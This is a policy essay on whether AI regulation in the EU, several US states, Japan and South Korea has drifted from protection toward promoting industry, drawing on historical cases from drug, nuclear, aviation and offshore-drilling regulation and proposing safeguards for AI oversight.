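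For some people, the delay will also last beyond December 2027. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Under the recitals, a firm that has sold just one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling identical ones afterwards. If the Lyon firm launches its software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to meet the requirements. If it intends the software for public authorities, it has until August 2030 to comply. By moving the deadline, lawmakers extended the exemption to another sixteen months of products. Most AI software changes quickly, so many firms will lose the exemption within a few years, but the rule also rewards firms for not making major improvements. A legislature that put protection first could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off date for the exemption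 and given newer systems until December 2027 to comply.

The postponement is partly a case of conflict between protection and the market, because lawmakers put the market first when they delayed the simple duties and enlarged the exemption. Late standards explain only why they delayed the technical duties. In the recitals, lawmakers also gave cost as a reason, writing that the expected rise in implementation costs "does not justify maintaining" the original date.

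One decision does not establish goal drift, especially since lawmakers strengthened other protections in the same law and set fixed dates for the duties to begin. The Commission had suggested that the duties begin once standards were available, or on the same dates at the latest. That would have given standards bodies some influence over when the law applied to the companies that employ many of their experts. The duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless lawmakers vote for another delay. Another delay after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence that lawmakers now put the market first.

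## What do AI laws outside the European Union show?

EU lawmakers changed the AI Act after passing it. American states have made many of their changes while the laws were still bills, so people who compare only enacted laws will miss them. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor signed a strict bill in 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it.

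### California's two bills

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

Lawmakers both strengthened and weakened the bill. An early draft in the legislative database LegiPlex would have created a state Frontier Model Division and required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A committee proposed adding outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Bustamante reports in a legal note that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the division and the perjury penalty in August 2024 in response to industry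 advice, and much of that advice came from Anthropic.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and some of his reasons were protective. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him, saying that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

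SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as the 2024 bill and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This suggests that the false sense of security was not his main worry, since he would then have wanted the law to cover smaller models too. His objection that the 2024 bill lacked a basis in evidence explains the new law better. He had asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 follows some of its advice by relying mainly on disclosure.

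| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
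| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages | Attorney general could sue for them | No such provision |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, and a court could have overruled the company's judgment of that risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own framework, which might allow the release. If the computing power used for training cost $1 billion and people died because the company broke the law, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million under SB 1047. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, and a company that promises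 little in its framework has fewer commitments it can violate.

Lawmakers had also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they made many changes "to address opposition concerns", including dropping audits planned for 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also narrowed the reporting of near misses. If somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the developer now has to report the theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A regulator that hears only about incidents that caused harm will be late to act on dangers that near misses could have revealed.

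Both texts open with findings declaring that California is leading the world in AI innovation. This market language stayed the same while lawmakers removed the release ban, so a reader could not have detected the change from the stated purpose, the first of the six signs.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, still added protection, since earlier Californian law had no special rules for these models. It forbids companies from punishing employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

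### New York rewrites its act

The first version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, in June 2025, contained no praise of innovation. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or seek fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat offences. Lawmakers had already removed a section on employees' rights that was in the bill introduced that March, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*.

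Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has no release ban, sets fines a tenth as large, and doesn't mention court orders to stop a violation. It opens with New York "leading the world" in AI innovation, in almost the same words as California's law. The copied wording is weak evidence of what New York's lawmakers wanted, but the loss of the ban matters.

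Hochul had a point about specificity, because nobody can say exactly when a risk becomes unreasonable. But the new text lets each company define its own risk thresholds, which leaves the public no surer of what is safe. Lawmakers also replaced a test based on computing expenditure with one based on revenue. The first version would have fully covered a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, while the second exempts it from most duties.

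In other respects the final act is stronger. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, compared with 100 in the first version. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, can add reporting requirements without a new law. An active office might protect people better than an unenforced ban, but *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that this one made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

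Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened registration for developers in November. The attorney general set up an enforcement team a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul's other decisions that month don't show a simple preference for business. She vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users of possible errors. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it, but she cited free speech and practical problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Within days she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The ban is the greater burden on companies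 because it closes a market, while a warning label costs little.

### Colorado replaces a law before it begins

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that made or used AI systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems also had to assess their effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but told lawmakers that he feared it would harm innovation and wanted changes before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

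In August 2025 Colorado lawmakers postponed the state's AI Act to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. In May lawmakers replaced the act with a narrower one that starts in January 2027, so neither version is in force as of December 2026. The new act drops the general duty of care and the mandatory assessments, but companies must still tell people when they use an AI system covered by the act, explain unfavourable decisions and, in many cases, offer a human review.

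A rejected applicant will be able to find out more about the decision and ask a person to review it. But she may not know that the software also rejected most other applicants of her ethnicity. An assessment could have revealed that. Colorado cut back its rules more than the EU, which delayed most of its rules for high-risk systems but kept them.

### Compromise or goal drift?

Most bills are weakened somewhat between the first draft and the final vote. Sponsors need the support of politicians who rank the goals differently, and may start by asking for more than they expect to get. Because a bill can be weakened without anyone changing their mind about what matters, a weakened bill is little evidence of goal drift by itself.

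Lawmakers' next steps are more informative. If they gave up audits only to win votes, supporters of audits are likely to try again when they have more votes or when an accident makes the danger clearer. If the goals have drifted, later laws are likely to start from the weaker text and weaken it further, even where supporters of protection have a majority.

Illinois provides some evidence for compromise. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed SB 315 with broad support, requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers' safety practices. California had dropped this duty less than a year earlier. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. Lawmakers modelled it on California's and New York's laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims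 to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). They therefore treated the milder text as something to build on. Hochul has said that New York could require a "kill switch", which would revive an idea from SB 1047. But none of these three states has enacted the release ban.

Colorado looks more like drift, because lawmakers had already compromised when they passed the 2024 act, then removed protections before they could learn how it worked. The case is not conclusive, since Polis had the same doubts when he signed the original. A new governor takes office in January 2027. If the narrower law survived under someone who didn't share those doubts, that would be stronger evidence of drift.

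The states may also have diverged because their laws address different types of harm. Colorado weakened rules against discrimination, while Illinois strengthened rules meant to prevent catastrophes. British and American officials made a similar choice when they rewrote the mandates of their AI safety institutes.

### Washington against the states

Some federal politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different laws and that the confusion would help China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, which would be hard to explain if the industry controlled Congress.

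President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025, directing agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order named Colorado's act as an example of a harmful law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but by November no federal law had stopped California's rules or New York's preparations.

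The argument for one national rule has some merit, since a model sold in New York is the same model in Texas. But the states that regulate the most powerful models have partly solved the problem of differing rules by copying each other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states. New York adopted the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer almost unchanged. Both states would let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

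Congress overrode state rules on securities in 1996 and on chemicals in 2016, but in both cases a federal agency already regulated the field or gained stronger powers to do so. The House's 2025 ban on state AI rules included no federal safety rules to replace them, so it would have been purely negative integration in Scharpf's terms. A future override would be easier to defend as protective if it kept the duties that states impose and added the Illinois audits.

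### Two laws that began with promotion

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 put promotion first from the beginning. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Under the act, the prime minister leads a headquarters for AI strategy, and companies are expected to cooperate with official policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI harms people and give advice, but the act contains no fines. It took full effect in September 2025.

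South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, promotes AI and imposes some binding duties on companies. The government must support AI research, data centres and smaller companies. Companies must tell users when a product uses certain kinds of AI, and must manage the risks of high-impact uses such as screening job applicants. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce their risks. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

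Japan's act gives people less legal protection than SB 53 does, but its goals haven't drifted, because its original aim was to promote AI. A law's strictness doesn't show whether its goals have drifted, since even a strict regime can drift and remain stricter than most. If Japanese lawmakers added fines for dangerous systems, the act's goals would shift towards protection.

The Korean act also became more protective before it passed. A 2023 draft contained the principle of permitting AI first and regulating it afterwards. Civic groups and the national human rights commission objected, and lawmakers removed the principle. So changes to a bill don't always favour the market, even when the bill is meant largely to promote an industry.

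### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much stricter federal rules than any of these states have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

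The plan's content is protective, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. His charge fits Stigler's version of capture, because Anthropic could afford compliance staff that a small rival could not.

The text of a bill would help in judging this. If the duties began only at a high revenue threshold, as in California and New York, most new competitors could grow for years before facing them. A licence requirement for every developer, however small, would support Sacks's view. So would a rule that made it practically impossible to publish a model's weights for others to use, if there were no good evidence that such models were dangerous.

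If the waiting period applies only to the leading company, its rivals can catch up, so a leader that proposes it is accepting a real disadvantage. But if each rival must also wait when it reaches the same level, the rule may preserve the leader's advantage. It would therefore be useful to know whether Anthropic would accept a version that let competitors catch up.

Anthropic's past conduct is ambiguous. In 2024 it advised Wiener to drop the proposed state division and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Now its chief executive wants the government to be able to stop training in advance. He may have become more worried as models improved, or Anthropic may now be large enough to benefit from strict rules. Internal documents could help distinguish these explanations, especially if they showed whether executives expected the law to reduce competition. A public commitment to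 keep supporting the bill even if Congress removed any advantage for large companies would also help.

After enactment, researchers could check whether officials ever blocked a training run at Anthropic, and whether independent testers agreed with the officials' decisions. They could also count how many new companies reached the frontier. Fewer newcomers would not prove capture, since training costs might have risen anyway, but it would be suspicious if officials repeatedly delayed Anthropic's rivals for risks they accepted at Anthropic.

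Both readings could be partly right. The Chicago packers profited from meat inspection, and the inspectors still rejected diseased animals. Congress could reduce the risk that Sacks describes by having the government, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators and by exempting small developers whose models pose no comparable danger.

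## What has halted or reversed the change?

Governments have most often made protection the priority again after a disaster. The American securities laws followed the 1929 crash, and Britain removed competitiveness from its regulators' duties for about ten years after the 2008 crisis. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Like Stigler, he thinks a small, rich industry normally beats many scattered investors. A crash makes investors angry enough that an ambitious politician can gain by organising them, and Congress passes strict laws. Then the public loses interest, regulators apply the laws half-heartedly, and lawmakers eventually trim them.

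Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, asked why the laws of the 1930s survived almost untouched for half a century, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 began to be cut back within a few years. Part of his answer is that after 1929 the public could see who the villains were, and the new laws were aimed at them. After 2008 the main danger was that one bank's failure would topple others, which is hard to picture, and the remedy was stricter lending, which borrowers dislike as much as bankers do. If he is right, protection should last longest when ordinary people understand the harm and gain nothing from looser rules. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, thinks regulators matter too, attributing differences between the reforms of banking and asset management to their ideas about what regulation is for and their concern for their reputations.

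Coffee's theory is hard to test, because the decline can take anything from a few years to a century. His first example, the Bubble Act of 1720, is also doubtful. The act banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter, and Coffee presents it as Parliament's furious reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company. But Parliament passed it in June, while the company's share price was still rising, and the company supported it to keep out competitors, as Coffee mentions in a footnote. He also argued that the EU resists the cycle because no single party can take it over. That argument looked more convincing in 2018, before the EU loosened its chemicals and AI rules.

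### Drug law after thalidomide

American drug law fits the theory better. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959, mainly because he thought companies overcharged patients and misled them with advertising, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. His first bill did not get enough support. Then thalidomide, a sedative prescribed for morning sickness, caused thousands of children abroad to be born with missing or shortened limbs. The United States had only 17 such births, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better safety data. Congress unanimously passed a revised bill in October 1962.

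After the thalidomide disaster, Kefauver got only part of what he wanted. Mikami (2017), in *Orphans in the Market*, notes that lawmakers had removed most of the provisions on price competition. But they did require companies to prove that drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. They also required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug, where previously a company could sell one if the agency had not objected within 60 days.

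The FDA has since come to accept less evidence for drug approvals. It usually read the 1962 law as requiring two good trials. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the share of approvals that met this standard fell from about 81 per cent in the mid-1990s to 53 per cent in 2015–17. By the paper's own count, 69 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2024 rested on a single trial. In February 2026, two FDA leaders made one trial plus supporting evidence the normal standard (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

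This looks like the second half of Coffee's curve, but patients as well as industry wanted faster approvals. AIDS patients demonstrated outside the FDA in 1988 because they were dying while they waited. One large trial can also be better evidence than two small ones, and Narayan and colleagues say they cannot tell what caused the trend. Congress has let the FDA accept less evidence, but companies must still supply it, and after 64 years they still cannot sell a new drug just because a deadline has passed.

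### Separating promotion from safety

After a disaster, reformers often find that the agency responsible for safety was also supposed to help the industry grow. They usually respond by separating the two tasks.

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry, according to *History*, an account by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Another official NRC history found that the Atomic Energy Commission gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. In 1965 its experts estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, but it did not publish the estimate until 1973. Congress broke up the commission in 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, while promotion and weapons went to an agency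 that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

The NRC inherited its predecessor's staff and some of its habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. NRC managers let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the managers had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner money, even though they had no duty to promote nuclear power.

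The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also had a double duty since 1958, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. In 1988, after a fire on an airliner, accident investigators urged it to require smoke detectors in a type of cargo hold that had none. The FAA declined because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in that type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed 110 people. That October Congress removed the promotion of the airline industry from the FAA's mandate, according to Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*. But part of the change only replaced "promote" with "encourage", and lawmakers wrote in their report on the bill that they did not intend to change how the FAA worked, only to address the public's perception of a conflict.

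Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that the pilots knew little about repeatedly pushed the nose down. By late 2016 the FAA had left 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. A House committee later found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Stricter wording in 1996 would probably not have prevented this. The FAA depended on Boeing because it had too few engineers who understood the aircraft and because Congress had encouraged it to delegate more.

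### The offshore regulator that came back together

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Later reviews called for separating safety enforcement from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, and by late 2011 separate bureaus handled them.

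The separate offshore drilling agencies lasted less than fifteen years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting them, Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The department expected faster permits and promised to keep its existing safety standards, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*. But in August it proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, Anchondo (2026) reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*.

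Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the response to the spill, warned in E&E News that in a merged agency "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm". The energy lawyer Jim Noe disputed that oil companies were behind the merger. Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026) reports his view that officials had discussed it for years as a way to improve efficiency. Both could be right, since a merger that improves efficiency can still put inspectors under a manager who wants to sell leases.

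Burgum could reunite the bureaus by order because a predecessor had separated them by order and Congress never wrote the separation into law. A president could not merge the NRC into the Department of Energy as easily, because the NRC is an independent agency by statute.

### The NRC's new mission

Congress instead changed the NRC's goals through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties and which President Biden signed. The act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares the agency's old and new mission statements. The old mission was to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The new one is to protect the public "by enabling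 the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The new statement still puts protection first, but it makes enabling the industry the means of achieving it.

The NRC at first argued that little had changed. It said that "efficiency" in the act meant the same as in its own 1991 principles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026). Then in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and it began what an NRC report calls "agencywide cultural reform".

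Several new rules followed in autumn 2026. The NRC now aims to resolve most outside challenges to licences in about a year and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reported. Under a rule announced in November, the NRC's independent committee of safety experts concentrates on new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

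The most interesting change lets a company that wants to sell a reactor design use the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's authorisation of a demonstration reactor to help show the NRC that the design is safe. This affects the separation of 1974, when Congress gave the promotion of nuclear power to what is now the Department of Energy and kept licensing away from it. The rule may do no harm, because the NRC still makes the final decision and data from a working reactor are valuable. But NRC reviewers will need the time and the nerve to question another agency's conclusions.

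The NRC's stated goals have drifted towards the market by the definition used here, because a Democratic president signed the change and a Republican one extended it. Its safety decisions may not have drifted. The test will be how it decides difficult cases in which a company's deadline is close and the evidence is incomplete.

### What caution costs

Supporters of the new mission object that a purely protective regulator can do a lot of harm by blocking useful technology. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* describes the purpose of the ADVANCE Act as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy. Trump complained in his order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had started commercial operation. Cheap gas, slow growth in demand and huge construction costs probably explain more of this than the NRC does. But delaying reactors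 can keep coal plants running, and nobody can identify the victims, as with drugs that are approved late. Researchers estimated in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants had caused about 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020.

People who breathe coal smoke can't protect themselves from it, so preventing their deaths is also a protective goal. A regulator could have a duty to count the lives lost through delay without a duty to increase sales. It would then approve a reactor faster if the alternative was coal, but would have no reason to hurry if it was wind. The ADVANCE Act does not draw this distinction, since it lists the deployment of nuclear energy separately from its benefits to society.

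### Other safeguards

When a statute ranks protection above growth, officials can cite it to a minister who asks them to put growth first, and outsiders can cite it in court. The evidence that this works is mixed. Britain's financial regulators have mostly kept protection first under such a ranking, but American chemicals law had one from 1976 and protected people badly because the EPA bore nearly all the burden of proof. A ranking probably works only if the burden of proof also favours protection.

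Independent funding is meant to stop a hostile legislature from cutting off a regulator's money. Congress therefore let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crisis, draw its money from the Federal Reserve. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for more money, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Fees from industry have a different weakness, which is that they give companies a chance to bargain with the regulator. The FDA began to charge drug companies in 1992, and its median review time, once 26.6 months, was 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the companies that pay. A permanent levy would give the companies less leverage.

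Published findings can help even when the body that publishes them cannot enforce them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can only make recommendations, but the FAA must respond to them. The board's 1988 warning about fires in cargo holds did not prevent the deaths of the passengers on ValuJet Flight 592. After the crash, however, it was publicly known that the FAA had been warned, and in 1998 the agency required fire detectors and extinguishing equipment in cargo holds.

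Outside advocates can force a regulator to listen to somebody other than the industry. In 1971 a citizens' group won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of reactors. In California, consumer groups can challenge insurance price increases, and the insurer pays their costs if they contribute substantially to the decision. One group claims to have saved policyholders billions of dollars. Insurers complain that the process delays increases they need and discourages them from covering homes threatened by wildfires.

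Limits on officials moving to industry are meant to keep them from going easy on future employers. A study of American patent examiners found that they granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who left for private law firms had mostly been tougher in court, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. A ban on such moves may therefore do more good where officials approve applications than where they prosecute.

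Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog for financial risk that would combine several of these safeguards. A compulsory levy on the industry would fund it. The watchdog's members would publicly assess proposed rules and might have the power to delay weak ones for up to a year. The president would appoint the first members, who would then choose their own successors, so that the next president could not simply replace them with opponents. The members might become a closed group, and Congress could still abolish the watchdog. The president could also remove members for cause, and legal protection against removal without cause has become less reliable. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause.

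### Proposals for AI

When AI companies admitted serious safety failures in September 2026, the White House responded with a voluntary accord instead of a law. The failures had no victims as visible as the thalidomide children. But lawmakers and others had already proposed or adopted several of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | AI version | Who proposed or adopted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory government testing | Developers must take part before they release an advanced model | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 2025 |
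| Separate regulator | An AI Authority for Britain | Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, 2025 |
| Funding outside the general budget | Large developers pay for the state's AI office | New York |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audits | Illinois, 2026 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outside testers work at the laboratories, and government can block risky training | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2026 |
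| Protection for employees who report dangers | A federal ban on retaliation | Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025 |
| Standing for injured people | A federal right to sue AI developers over defective products | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, 2025 |

Two of these proposals would mix promotion with safety from the start. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run the tests. The department has supercomputers and weapons scientists, so it could probably run them well, but it also runs the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to speed up research with AI. Lord Holmes's authority would have to consider whether a restriction improves Britain's international competitiveness, much as the financial regulator did before 2008. The right to sue developers might make companies more careful, but it would not let anyone challenge a lenient regulator.

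The AI safety institutes are more like the air crash investigators than the FAA, because they cannot block anything. Their influence therefore comes mainly from publishing, and the American centre has mostly stopped publishing. Congress could require it to publish its findings after a fixed delay, except for details that would help attackers, which it would report to a congressional committee. This would cost little and give the centre no new power over companies.

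Staff moves between the institutes and AI companies are a harder problem. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A long ban on such moves would make it difficult to hire people who can earn several times as much at a company, and an institute without them would have to rely on what the companies tell it. A ban of a year or two on dealing with one's former agency would deter fewer experts, but might not change how testers treat a company they hope to join.

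The self-regulatory organisation that Jay Clayton's task force is considering would have plenty of experts. But if AI companies employed its testers, those testers would have much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing engineers who certified the 737 MAX. A public agency could reduce that conflict by choosing the testers, paying them from a levy and seeing all their results.
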